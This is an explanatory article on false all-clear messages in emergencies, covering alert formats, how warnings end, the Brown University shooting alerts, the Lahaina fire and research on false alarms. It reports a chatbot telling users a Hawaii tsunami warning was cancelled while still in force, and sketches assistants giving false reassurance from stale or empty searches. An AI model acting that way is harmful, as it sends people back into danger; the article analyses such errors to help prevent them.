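# False all-clear messages in emergencies and what they teach about AI systems that relay safety information

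## How public warnings are issued, changed and ended

A public warning is an official message that a hazard threatens people in some area and that they should act to protect themselves. An all-clear is a message that the danger is absent or over and that protective action can stop. A false all-clear is one given while the danger persists, and it may lead people to leave shelter or return to evacuated streets while they are still at risk. It can come from the officials who issued the warning, from a neighbour, or from an AI chatbot that has misread a web page. Recognising a false all-clear takes some knowledge of how warnings work, because officials can end or withdraw a warning in several ways, and not all of them mean that people are safe.

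### From detection to the public

A warning begins when a person or an instrument, such as a National Weather Service forecaster, a sheriff's deputy or a river gauge, detects a hazard. Only an alerting authority may decide to warn the public. This is a body with the legal mandate to issue, change or end public warnings for a given hazard and area. *Course Summary*, training material from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes the authority from the alert originator, the person who enters the alert.

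In the United States, these authorities send their messages through one federal gateway, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS). More than 2,000 of them use it, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), an order and set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone carriers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS)* (2026) traces the gateway to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama sent no alerts about the storm over the broadcast system before landfall, and the Department of Homeland Security created IPAWS the next year.

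To send public alerts, an authority applies to FEMA for access and obtains FEMA-approved alert software. When the authority sends an alert, FEMA's gateway authenticates the sender and checks that the message fits the required data format, but nobody at FEMA checks whether the message is true. The authority decides the text, area and duration of the alert, and whether to update or cancel it. A false message therefore goes through if it comes from an authorised sender in the correct format, which is how a false missile alert could reach phones across Hawaii in 2018.

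The gateway sends the message out through multiple channels. Most sirens belong to local systems, and a plain siren carries no text, so people who hear one have to look elsewhere to learn what the hazard is, which area it affects and when the warning ends.

Radio, television, cable and satellite services carry alerts over the Emergency Alert System (EAS). A station can receive an alert by listening to another station and then repeat it, which the FCC calls a "daisy chain". Audio tones at the start of the alert encode the type of emergency, the area and the expiry time. Stations also check IPAWS over the internet for a fuller digital version, which they must air if there is one. They may decline to carry state and local alerts, though most carry them.

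Mobile carriers take Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA) from IPAWS and transmit them from cell towers to every compatible phone in the area, without needing a sign-up or a list of numbers. The text can be up to 360 characters long. Carriers must cover the whole target area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile, but the FCC makes exceptions for older phones and networks and for phones with location services off. Carriers differ in how they repeat an alert after the first transmission. In letters to the FCC in 2021, AT&T reported repeating alerts every 60 seconds, T-Mobile reported repeating a test message six times at five-minute intervals on its newer networks, and Verizon reported repeating alerts once, after one minute.

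Apps, websites and digital road signs can get IPAWS alerts from a public internet feed. A company signs a memorandum of agreement with FEMA, then reads the feed and displays the alerts in its own format.

The newest link in the warning chain is AI intermediaries, systems such as chatbots, search summaries, voice assistants and translators that stand between the issuer of a safety message and the person who acts on it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance*, Gupta, Mansoor and Purohit (2026) wrote 40 prompts based on real IPAWS alerts. Typically, someone who is pregnant or hard of hearing has just received a flood warning and asks how to stay safe. The researchers gave each prompt to three open-weight models, once as text and once as recorded speech, and no model was reliably consistent between the two. None of the three is a leading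 commercial assistant, and the study measured whether the answers agreed with each other, not whether they were correct. Still, the results point to how these systems differ from older links. A siren controller or television station reproduces the issuer's message, while a language model writes a new one and can get the end of a warning wrong.

### The data format and its fields

The older links can reproduce a message faithfully because they share a format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). OASIS, an international nonprofit standards body, published the relevant version, *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, in 2010. A CAP message is a file of labelled fields, each defined by the standard. Nine entries in the standard concern how a warning ends.

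| Field or value | Definition in CAP 1.2 | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `identifier` | "A number or string uniquely identifying this message, assigned by the sender" | Yes |
| `sender` | "Identifies the originator of this alert"; globally unique | Yes |
| `sent` | "The time and date of the origination of the alert message" | Yes |
| `status` | "The code denoting the appropriate handling of the alert message". *Actual*: "Actionable by all targeted recipients". *Exercise*: "Actionable only by designated exercise participants". *Test*: "Technical testing only, all recipients disregard" | Yes |
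| `msgType` | "The code denoting the nature of the alert message". *Alert*: "Initial information requiring attention by targeted recipients". *Update*: "Updates and supercedes" the earlier messages listed in `references`. *Cancel*: "Cancels" the earlier messages listed there | Yes |
| `references` | The earlier messages that this one refers to, each given by its sender, identifier and time sent | No |
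| `area` | The geographic area to which the information applies: a text description, with optional polygons, circles or area codes | No, but any `area` needs the text description |
| `expires` | "The expiry time of the information of the alert message" | No |
| `responseType`: *AllClear* | "The subject event no longer poses a threat or concern"; any follow-on action goes in the `instruction` field | No |

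The `expires` field gives the time when the information in a warning expires, but the flood itself may end earlier or later. If the issuer leaves the field out, each recipient may set its own policy on when the message stops being in effect, so two apps could treat the same warning differently.

`references` links each later message in a series to the earlier ones. A program that has only the first message can't tell that the issuer has replaced or cancelled it, because the message still looks valid. The program has to find the later messages and follow their references back. Devices also need a consistent identifier to recognize a repeated alert. Carriers substitute numbers of their own, so a phone that moves between networks can show the same alert twice. The FCC suspects this caused some of the duplicate alerts during the 2025 Los Angeles County wildfires.

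CAP also has a field named `scope`, which is easy to misread because it records the warning's intended audience (public, restricted or private). The hazard, area and period the warning covers have to come from the event name, `area` and `expires`.

The `status` field lets machines separate a test from an emergency more easily than people can. FEMA scheduled a nationwide broadcast test for 17 November 2026, the first since 2023 (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide Emergency Alert System Test Set for November*). On the day, viral posts claimed that the test would start a 90-day blackout, and FEMA had to explain that it would last one minute and required no action (Bressner, 2026, *Stay calm — the government is just testing the emergency alert system today*).

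### Five ways in which a warning ends or is withdrawn

A warning lapses without any message when the time in its `expires` field passes. The issuer has given no new information about the hazard, and a flood can outlast its warning if nobody extends it. Google's *Event changes or expiration*, a guide for agencies that publish CAP alerts, nonetheless ranks expiry first among the ways to end an alert, ahead of an Update marked AllClear, with Cancel last. That order makes sense for keeping old alerts out of a feed, since an alert with an end time lapses even if the issuer forgets about it, but it is a poor guide to what residents need to hear.

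A downgrade replaces a warning with a lower-level alert, as when a tsunami warning becomes a tsunami advisory. The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) has no code for a downgrade, but the issuer can send an Update with a milder event name or a lower value in the `severity` field. Anyone who reads only that the warning has ended will not know that an advisory has replaced it.

A cancellation is the issuer's formal ending of a warning before its expiry time, for all or part of the area. Google reproduces a real one from 5 January 2013, when a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off Alaska. The West Coast/Alaska Tsunami Warning Center sent its first message within about three minutes. Two hours after the earthquake, it used sea-level data to cancel the warning for the coast from the north tip of Vancouver Island to Cape Fairweather, Alaska. The message's event name is "Tsunami Cancellation", but its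 `msgType` is Update, not Cancel, and its `responseType` is None, not AllClear. The instruction tells people to stay out of hazard zones until local emergency officials indicate that it is safe to return. The `area` field contains a circle of zero radius at the site of the earthquake. The stretch of coast appears in the headline and in a list of weather-service zone codes, so a program that relied only on `area` would not find it.

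An all-clear goes further than any of these, because the issuer affirms that the danger has gone. CAP had no AllClear value until version 1.2. Before that, issuers used Cancel instead, and many kept doing so. Gary Ham, then systems architect for the IPAWS gateway, stressed the difference between the two in *CAP Cancel question* (Ham, 2019), an email exchange among people who work on CAP and on US alerting. He explained that a Cancel takes a phone alert out of service, which is "semantically different" from an affirmative all-clear. He added that the original technical standard for phone alerts did not allow AllClear, but he was unsure about its successor.

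A retraction withdraws an earlier message because it was wrong, whereas the other four end or reduce a warning that may have been right. CAP has no separate code for retractions either. It has a `msgType` called Error, but recipients use that to reject a message. In OASIS's scenario for repudiating a false alarm, officials issue a cancellation that refers to the mistaken alert. Telephone-dialling systems stop calling, highway signs reset, and broadcasters air the cancellation.

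The CAP code Cancel can mean that the flood is over, that there was never going to be a flood, or only that transmitters should stop. An OASIS issue note from the CAP committee's discussions lists several ways to cancel, "each with subtle meanings", and describes Cancel as closer to "Revoke". The ambiguity matters most for apps and AI intermediaries, which may get no human explanation with the code. Ham wrote that the meaning of Cancel is "undefined" on the public IPAWS feed, and that whoever reads the feed has to interpret it.

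### What a phone does when the warning is cancelled

Canceling an alert makes no visible change on a phone that has already shown it. The cell towers stop transmitting the alert, so phones that enter the area later do not receive it, and it leaves the active feeds, but no second message goes out. FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) and *IPAWS Newsletter* (2022) advise authorities to send a new alert if they want the public to know about the cancellation. The original alert stays on the phone, since the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements* (2025) requires phones to keep an alert for at least 24 hours or until the owner deletes it. That requirement dates from 2018 and the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; Emergency Alert System*. If a network repeats an alert just once, after a minute, as Verizon described in 2021, transmissions to phones will already have ended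 by the time an authority cancels the alert two hours later.

According to Ham, an Update removes the old message from broadcast and replaces it with a new one, which goes to phones in the new message's area. People who have left that area or switched off alerts will not get it.

Ham wrote that a Cancel has almost no effect on radio and television, because stations rarely repeat an alert and the code does not produce a new broadcast. In the OASIS scenario, by contrast, broadcasters air the cancellation. FEMA, like Ham, expects that stations will probably not forward updates or cancellations. Ham also noted that IPAWS rejects a Cancel for a message that has already expired.

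### An invented flood warning

Suppose a county's emergency office issues a flood warning at 14:00 that covers the whole county and expires at 20:00. At 16:00 it cancels the warning for the northern half only. At 16:40 it reinstates the warning there, with the same expiry time.

| Time | What the county does | Warning in the north | Warning in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Issues the warning | In force | In force |
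| 16:00 | Cancels it for the north | Not in force | In force |
| 16:40 | Reinstates it for the north | In force | In force |
| 20:00 | Nothing; the warning expires | Not in force | Not in force |

In CAP the 14:00 message is an Alert. A Cancel at 16:00 would cancel the whole message and end the warning in the south as well, so the county instead sends an Update that refers to the 14:00 message and lists only the southern half as the warned area. At 16:40 it sends a second Update that covers the whole county again. Phones in the north that showed the warning at 14:00 still have it at 16:20, with no sign that the county has ended it there. A reader can't tell from these messages whether the river fell and rose again or the county misjudged it at 16:00.

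At 16:20 a resident of the south asks an AI assistant whether the flood warning is still on. The warning remains in effect there until 20:00, because the cancellation applies only to the north. At 16:50 a resident of the north asks the same question. The answer is again yes, because the county reinstated the warning there at 16:40.

Now suppose the assistant relies on a copy of the county's web page saved at 16:05, which includes a notice that the warning is cancelled for the northern half. It could wrongly reassure both residents. It would mislead the southern resident if it dropped the words "for the northern half", a mistake it could avoid by reading the copy carefully. Careful reading would not help the northern resident, because the copy is out of date and the assistant needs the 16:40 message. An older copy, from 15:00, would by luck give both residents the right answer, but it would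 give the wrong one to a northern resident who asked at 16:20.

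## What counts as a false all-clear

A false all-clear is a claim of safety sent to people who are still in danger. An assistant gives one if it tells the southern resident at 16:20 that the flood warning is over.

An all-clear is false if the danger remains, even if the sender acted in good faith and took care. Whether the sender is to blame is a separate question. A sheriff who misreads a river gauge can send people back to a flooded street, just as a prankster can. Even an official with good evidence that the river had peaked has given a false all-clear if it had not.

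In most of the hard cases, the difficulty is deciding whether a message claimed that people were safe. Few people use the words "all clear". They say that police have caught the gunman or that firefighters have contained the fire, and listeners infer that the danger is over. A workable test is to count a message as an all-clear if an ordinary recipient with no other information would conclude from it that they could stop sheltering, evacuating or staying away, even if it doesn't say so. The test's obvious weakness is that people read the same sentence differently, and nobody surveys them during an emergency to find out how they understood it.

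A message is a false all-clear only if the people it addresses are still in danger when they rely on it. A cancellation that was correct when the county issued it becomes a false all-clear if an assistant repeats it after the county has reinstated the warning.

### False alarms and missed warnings

| | The danger persists for the recipients | The recipients are in no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Message tells people to protect themselves | True warning | False alarm |
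| Message tells people they can stop | False all-clear | True all-clear |
| No message | Missed warning | Nothing to report |

A false alarm warns of a danger that does not exist or does not arrive, and the message that ends it is a true all-clear. People confuse false alarms with false all-clears because both usually end with an official retracting a message. The 2018 Hawaii missile alert was a false alarm, and the true all-clear took 38 minutes to reach phones. The delay prolonged people's fear but did not expose them to a missile.

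A missed warning and a false all-clear both leave people unprotected, but they differ in what people are likely to do next. Someone who has heard nothing may still notice smoke or get a call from a friend and act on it, while someone told that the danger is over has a reason to discount the smoke. A false all-clear also takes more to correct, because the sender must retract it as well as issue a warning.

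Several of these errors occurred in Providence, Rhode Island, on the evening of 13 December 2025, when a gunman killed two students and wounded nine other people at Brown University, then escaped. *Students, community frustrated with official response after Brown University shooting* (Wieffering, Tau and colleagues, 2025) reports that Emely Vallee, who lives about a mile away with two young children, said she received "absolutely nothing" in the way of alerts. In March, the city had replaced its mobile app with a web-based system that required residents to register online. The mayor, Brett Smiley, said the city had sent multiple alerts through the new system, so for Vallee this was a missed warning even though the city had issued one.

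Brown's own alerts that evening included a false alarm. At 5:27 p.m. the university's Department of Public Safety reported shots near Governor Street, and at 6:10 p.m. it called the report "unfounded", according to *‘Unimaginably tragic’*, the student newspaper's timeline (Bi and Ruiz, 2025). The retraction was correct, but it covered only those reported shots. The gunman was still at large, so the message would have been a false all-clear for anyone who thought "unfounded" referred to the whole emergency.

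A broader category, false reassurance, covers any message that makes conditions sound safe while an official warning is in force, even if it never says that a warning has ended. The neighbouring Rhode Island School of Design came close to false reassurance. At 4:28 p.m., six minutes after Brown had warned of an active shooter, the school alerted its students to police activity around Brook and Thayer Streets and told them to avoid the area. It did not use the words "active shooter" until 5:30 p.m. "Police activity" could just as easily describe a traffic accident, but the school did not say that the danger was over, and its advice to stay away was sound.

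### Five kinds of false all-clear

A premature all-clear comes from someone who knew there was a danger but was wrong about when it ended. In Chile in 2010, for example, officials called off a tsunami warning while waves were still reaching the coast. More information about the hazard would have prevented the mistake.

A message's scope is the hazard, area and period it covers. An accurate message can still mislead people if someone leaves out one of these when passing it on. An assistant makes this error of scope when it drops "for the northern half" from a county's flood notice.

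An invented all-clear has no official message behind it. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, told users that a tsunami warning for Hawaii had been cancelled while it was still in force. Checking with the agency that issued the warning immediately reveals that an all-clear was invented, but it doesn't reveal a premature one, because the agency itself gave the all-clear too soon.

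Tone or technical wording can also imply an all-clear. The speaker may say nothing untrue, and a colleague might understand the message perfectly, but the public hears that the danger is over. This happens when officials say that a fire is "contained" or that a shooting suspect is "in custody".

An expired alert, or the absence of one, isn't a message, so on a strict reading it cannot be a false all-clear. It becomes one when a person or a program takes it to mean that the danger is over and says so. For example, firefighters had contained a small brush fire on Maui by 10:09 p.m. on 13 August 2025. Minutes later, Maui Now's *Maui Lani brush fire extinguished* (2025) accurately reported that the alert on the county's emergency app had expired and that no others were in place. Officials did not declare the fire extinguished until 11:43 p.m. An assistant that looked for alerts at 10:30 p.m.,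 found none and answered that the fire was out would have claimed more than any official had.

One message can belong to more than one kind, especially after several people have passed it on.

### The suspect "in custody" at Brown University

Brown's two campus police dispatchers received reports of gunfire at 4:04 p.m. (Shea, 2026, *Brown external review identifies security, leadership gaps in mass shooting response*). The university sent its first alert 18 minutes later. The table shows what happened to the claim about custody after that.

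| Time (p.m.) | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4:22 | Brown | First alert: active shooter near the Barus and Holley engineering building; lock doors and stay hidden |
| 4:38 | Police | Officers report one person in custody in a nearby academic building |
| 4:42 | Police | Officers report one person detained in a vehicle |
| 4:50 | Brown | Second alert: "Continue to shelter at this time. One suspect is in custody." |
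| 5:11 | Brown | Third alert: "Police do not have a suspect in custody" |
| About 5:11 | CNN | An anchor reports that one suspect is in custody |
| 5:44 | President Trump | Post on Truth Social: "the FBI is on the scene. The suspect is in custody." |
| 5:53 | Brown | Fifth alert: the "situation remains ongoing" |
| 6:03 | President Trump | Second post: "The suspect is NOT in custody" |

The two police entries come from dispatch records that Fox News obtained. The records do not show whether either detention prompted the 4:50 alert, but a detention evidently did. According to The Brown Daily Herald (2025), Brown's president, Christina Paxson, wrote to parents that evening that campus police had at one point heard that someone was in custody, but that this person was ruled out after questioning. The sentence "One suspect is in custody" may therefore have been literally true at 4:50, in that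 police were holding someone they suspected. The university's mistake was to announce this in words that most people would take to mean that police had caught the gunman.

The alert's full text, which is still on the university's website as Brown University's *Urgent* (2025), makes it hard to call the alert a false all-clear. The instruction to keep sheltering comes immediately before the claim that a suspect was in custody, and an instruction to lock doors, silence phones and stay hidden comes immediately after it. A student who read the whole alert would have had no reason to come out. It is better described as a false reassurance with fairly good safeguards. Brown University withdrew it 21 minutes later in an alert that also began with the order to stay sheltered, so the advice never changed.

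The caution in Brown's alert was lost once other people repeated its claim that a suspect was in custody. CNN's report relied on the alert, according to Mediaite's *Shooting at Brown University Kills 2 People and Injures 8 Others*, and went out at about the time Brown was retracting it. President Trump posted 33 minutes after the retraction, and the White House's X account shared his post a minute later. Trump wrote "The suspect" where Brown had written "One suspect", so his wording no longer allowed for others. *Trump’s posts on Brown shooting, Reiner killing highlight a rush to post* (Sherman and Jacobson, 2025) quotes sentences from the post, none of which advises people to shelter. The post was an implied false all-clear, because someone who knew only that the FBI was on the scene and the suspect was in custody would reasonably conclude that the danger was over. The label is debatable,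 since Trump didn't tell anyone to go outside. At least one student saw the risk and replied online: "please do not believe trump and stay inside."

Trump said in his correction that Brown's police had "reversed their previous statement", but he didn't mention that they had done so 52 minutes earlier. A reader could easily have thought the reversal had just happened.

Two reviews of the response appeared on 28 August 2026, and their discussion of alerts was mostly about sending them. Teneo, a consultancy hired by Brown, found that the university had too few dispatchers on duty, that they were not authorised to send an alert without a supervisor's approval, and that someone should have sounded the campus siren (summarised in The Brown Daily Herald's *External review finds Dec. 13 shooting likely could not have been prevented*). In response, Brown University's *Safety and Security Action Plan*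 (2026) promises to clarify which staff may issue alerts in which situations, train more people outside the dispatch centre to send them, and make the siren policy clearer.

The Police Executive Research Forum, a research and consulting firm, conducted the city's review and drew much of its information from the agencies it was assessing. It praised the response overall but found problems with alerts. Ocean State Media's *Providence gets high marks for Brown shooting response, but report flags gaps* (2026) reports that city officials had learned of the shelter-in-place order from the news and that the city had no clearly defined framework for its own warnings. The firm recommended rules on when to send broad alerts, who approves them and how to send follow-up information. The city has since installed a new notification system, set up tiered procedures for emergency communication and updated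 its standard messages.

These remedies mainly address late and missing warnings, which is understandable after an 18-minute wait for the first alert. They would do less to prevent an error like the one at 4:50. The item on alerts in Brown's plan does not require anyone to confirm a custody report before announcing it, and if more people can send alerts quickly, they can also send mistaken ones quickly. The recommendation on follow-up information comes closest to addressing the problem, since it would at least establish a set way to issue corrections.

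The end of the shelter order tests a different part of the definition. At 5:42 a.m. the next day, Brown University, citing Providence police, announced that the order had ended for the entire campus, although parts of it were still a crime scene. The gunman was still free. On 15 December, Brown University's *Community Advisory* (2025) relayed the local police's view that there was no "immediate threat to Brown or the local community". That afternoon, an FBI official described the gunman as probably still "armed and dangerous", and the police chief said investigators were still trying to find out whether the gunman was in Providence. The gunman turned out to be no longer a danger to Brown. He killed a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor in Massachusetts that same day, and police found him dead in New Hampshire on 18 December.

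So the danger persisted, but not for the people the police had reassured. Neither message was a false all-clear for Brown, though the police could not be sure of that at the time. Either message would have badly misled a resident of the Boston suburbs who took it to mean that the threat had passed.

### "100% contained" in Lahaina

On 8 August 2023, a wildfire destroyed much of Lahaina, a town on the Hawaiian island of Maui, and killed more than 100 people. A downed power line had started a smaller fire there early that morning, and Maui County declared it "100% contained" shortly before 9 a.m. At 2:55 p.m., someone reported a grass fire in the same area, above the Lahaina Bypass, and it spread into the town. Maui Now's *Critical minutes* takes the 2:55 p.m. time from the *Lahaina Fire Comprehensive Timeline Report* (Kerber and Alkonis, 2024), which the state's attorney general commissioned.

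Whether the announcement was a false all-clear depends first on whether there was one fire or two. If the afternoon fire had a new cause, such as another fallen line, the county was right about the morning fire and a new danger arose later. If the afternoon fire grew out of the morning one, the danger had never ended. Kerber and Alkonis did not settle this. Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2024) reported that their chronology left the evidence on whether the power was off to the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. In October 2024 the Maui Fire Department, which had worked with the bureau, concluded that it was a single fire. Current had returned to broken power lines in the morning and set vegetation alight. Crews left in the early afternoon believing that the fire was out, but its remains rekindled in the wind.

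The danger therefore still existed when the county made its announcement, although nobody knew it. It is less clear whether "100% contained" is a claim of safety. Firefighters call a fire contained when they have a line around it that they expect to hold. The percentage measures how much of the fire's edge has such a line, so a fire can be 100% contained and still be burning inside it. In that sense, the county's statement was probably true at 9 a.m. and for about six hours afterward.

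Officials defend such statements as accurate. After the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, the FBI's director, Kash Patel, posted that the person responsible was in custody. Less than two hours later, he posted that the person had been released. Police arrested the man eventually charged more than a day after the shooting. Patel told an interviewer that he had no regrets because the FBI had had a subject, interviewed him and let him go. He conceded only that he could have worded the post "a little better".

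The defence has some force, because an official can't foresee every misreading and technical terms exist because they are precise. But an official who uses a technical term in a public announcement has to consider its ordinary meaning. Including "100%" made a misreading more likely, since people could take it to mean that nothing remained to be done. A resident who had been ready to leave that morning could reasonably have unpacked the car. A technically true statement can be a false all-clear, and the Lahaina announcement was an implied one, made in good faith.

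The announcement's wording doesn't show how much harm it did, since we can't tell from it how many residents saw the message or relaxed because of it. Much else also went wrong that day. Civil Beat (2024), reporting on the official chronology, described communication breakdowns between emergency officials and first responders that interfered with their decisions. After 27 days, the county used the same phrase, "100% contained," for the fire that destroyed the town. By then that fire had burned about 2,170 acres and damaged or destroyed 2,207 structures, according to Maui Now's *27 days later, the Lahaina fire is now 100% contained* (2023).

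Fire departments can report containment without giving a false all-clear if they add what people should still do. Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources headlined a notice about a fire on Oahu in August 2025 *KUNIA ROAD WILDFIRE 100% CONTAINED IN WEST O‘AHU* (2025), and an official quoted in it called the fire "secure". But the department also asked anyone who sees signs that the fire has spread beyond the contained area to call 911 immediately, which lets readers know that the fire could still escape. People who see only the headline, or a summary of it, miss that warning.

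## How sure to be before telling people they are safe

Nobody who ends a warning can be certain that the danger has passed. The crews who left the Lahaina fire in the early afternoon believed it was out. Officials need a way to decide how much doubt they can accept, and so does an AI assistant when someone asks it whether they can go home. Under a simple rule from decision theory, an all-clear requires far stronger evidence than a warning. This depends on the premise that a needless warning does little harm, which researchers still dispute.

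### The threshold rule

Suppose a county is deciding whether to lift a flood warning. Let *p* be the probability that the danger persists, *L* the loss if the county lifts the warning while the danger persists, and *W* the loss if it keeps the warning after the danger has passed.

| | Danger persists (probability *p*) | Danger has gone (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the all-clear | *L* | 0 |
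| Keep the warning | 0 | *W* |

On average, giving the all-clear costs *pL* and keeping the warning costs (1 − *p*)*W*. The all-clear is the better choice only when *pL* < (1 − *p*)*W*. Adding *pW* to both sides gives *p*(*L* + *W*) < *W*, so the county should give the all-clear only when

*p* < *W* / (*L* + *W*)

Suppose releasing people into a flood is 50 times as bad as keeping them away needlessly, so *L* = 50*W*. The limit is then 1/51, or about 2%. The 50 is illustrative. The limit would be about 9% if releasing them were 10 times as bad, and about 0.1% if it were 1,000 times as bad.

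The county can use the same limit to decide when to issue a warning. With *L* = 50*W*, a 3% chance of a flood is high enough to warn people and too high to give the all-clear, even though there is a 97% chance that they are safe.

Medical researchers have proposed the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, trace it to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years earlier. It is not widely used outside teaching, mainly, they argue, because it requires a figure for how bad each outcome would be. When nobody can supply one, they suggest calculating (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, and asking whether doing too little is at least that many times as bad as doing too much. An official who sees a 5% chance that a gunman is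 still on campus would ask whether releasing students into danger is at least 19 times as bad as keeping them locked in for another hour. Most people could answer that without putting a figure on either outcome.

For volcanoes, Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, give the rule as "protect if *P* > *C*/*L*", where *C* is the cost of an evacuation. This is the same rule, because their *L* is the whole loss from failing to protect people, which equals *L* + *W* in the notation above. In their example for Vesuvius, a three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 a person. They valued a life at €800,000 or more, inferring this from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move away from the volcano. If one evacuee in ten would otherwise have died in an eruption, the authorities should evacuate once its probability passes 10%. This limit is higher than 2% because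 the evacuation is long and expensive and most people would have survived without it. It is still much lower than many volcanologists would like, because a scientist who calls for an evacuation at 10% will usually have raised a false alarm.

Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, applied the same reasoning to letting people go home. Each day, the authorities compare the cost of one more day of accommodation and disruption with the chance that another eruption starts that day. Spread over 90 days, the Vesuvius evacuation costs about €89 a person per day. On those figures, keeping people away for another day is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption that day is above roughly 0.1%. This threshold is so much lower than 10% because each decision covers only one day and the authorities can reconsider it the next. Woo's approach is meant for cases where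 waiting is costly, such as when farmers cannot tend their land. Where society can bear the disruption, he thinks simple precaution may be enough.

### What a search that finds nothing is worth

An assistant's only evidence that people are safe may be that its search found no alert. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the search misses alerts and what share of the people asking are in a place that has one. The table shows results for 1,000 queries using a search that misses 30% of active alerts. All the inputs are illustrative.

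| | If 10% of queries concern a place under an alert | If 30% do |
|---|---|---|
| Places under an active alert | 100 | 300 |
| Active alerts that the search misses | 30 | 90 |
| Places with no alert | 900 | 700 |
| Searches that find nothing | 930 | 790 |
| Chance of an active alert when the search finds nothing | 30/930 = 3.2% | 90/790 = 11.4% |

The table assumes that the search never returns a nonexistent alert, but AI systems sometimes raise false alarms.

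The second column is probably closer to a real emergency. People seldom ask whether a flood warning is still in force unless they have heard of one, seen the water or noticed the neighbours packing. The proportion of askers who are under an alert therefore rises when a wrong answer would do the most harm. Even a long record of correct answers on days without an emergency is weak evidence of how accurate an assistant will be during one.

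To bring the chance of an active alert down to 2%, the search could miss no more than 18% of alerts in the first case and fewer than 5% in the second. A second search helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first, so it adds nothing if both read the same stale copy of the county's page. If the reasons do differ, searching twice lowers the chance of an active alert to 1.0% in the first case and 3.7% in the second.

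The table gives the chance that an alert is in force, but *p* in the rule is the chance that the danger is real, and many alerts are false alarms. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false, so a 3.2% chance of a warning might mean only a 0.8% chance of a tornado, which is below the 2% limit. Some tornadoes also strike without warning, which pushes that figure back up. Even so, for hazards with frequent false alarms, silence is better evidence of safety than the table suggests.

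The stronger reason for caution is that an assistant usually has an option besides releasing people or keeping them in a shelter. It can say that it found no alert but may have missed one, and that the county's emergency office will know. Someone who was safe all along would lose perhaps a minute checking. If *W* is a minute and *L* is a life, the limit is far below 2%, and no ordinary search would be reliable enough to meet it.

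### Whether people stop listening

Officials have no such easy alternative, and for them *W* may be larger than it looks. If people learn from false alarms to ignore the next warning, then the harm of a needless warning includes deaths in some later disaster. If this "cry wolf" effect made a needless warning five times as harmful as its disruption alone, the limit would rise from 2% to 9%, with *L* unchanged.

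Most of the research concerns tornadoes in the United States and relies on the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different ratios, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. They also estimated that false alarms mattered about as much as how early the warning came. By their estimates, the National Weather Service could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes. This is the most worrying result in the field because it is based on deaths rather than opinions. But casualty records do not show whether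 the people who died had ignored a warning.

Over three years, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned households in 17 counties within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning there and asked what people had done. They completed 804 interviews. They estimated that where a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, people's odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower and their odds of sheltering were about 39% lower.

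People did not seem to know how many false alarms they lived with. When asked to rate the frequency from 1 ("never") to 10, almost 65% answered 1 or 2, although the actual false-alarm ratio was over 50% in most of the areas. Their ratings also did not predict what they did. Trainor and colleagues could not explain how a ratio that people fail to notice changes their behaviour, and they urged "significant caution" about the result. Only 11% of the households they tried to survey took part.

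Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, found no such effect in a much larger sample. They ran four online surveys with 4,162 respondents in the southeastern states, where most US tornado deaths occur. Neither the county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning. On average, respondents estimated the ratio at 39%, but in their own counties it was closer to 87%. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it may be because people who shelter every time have more chances to notice that no tornado came. After a false alarm, respondents mostly reported relief. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38% said they would second-guess it.

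It is hard to say which survey to believe. Trainor and colleagues asked about one recent warning, which is easier to remember accurately, while Lim and colleagues surveyed five times as many people. About 30% of Lim's respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been false, which means many of them had no experience of a warning that came true.

Newer studies from Japan offer some evidence of a real effect but don't settle how it arises. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, looked at 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where the false-alarm ratio was higher. Because Japan publishes little about past warnings, they gave each municipality the ratio for its prefecture, and calculated that ratio from the 2018 floods themselves as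 a stand-in for earlier years. There were only four prefectures, so the data are weaker than the number of municipalities suggests, and any other difference between the prefectures could have produced the pattern. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of flood-prone Kyushu. Again, people's impressions bore no clear relation to the actual ratio. But those who believed false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues found. The effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a flood didn't come.

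Experiments can rule out differences between places, but they are less realistic. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which participants received advice on whether to salt against overnight ice. Participants followed and trusted the advice less when 68% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 64% were. The effect was moderate, and according to Lim and colleagues' summary of the same experiment, lowering the ratio did not significantly improve compliance.

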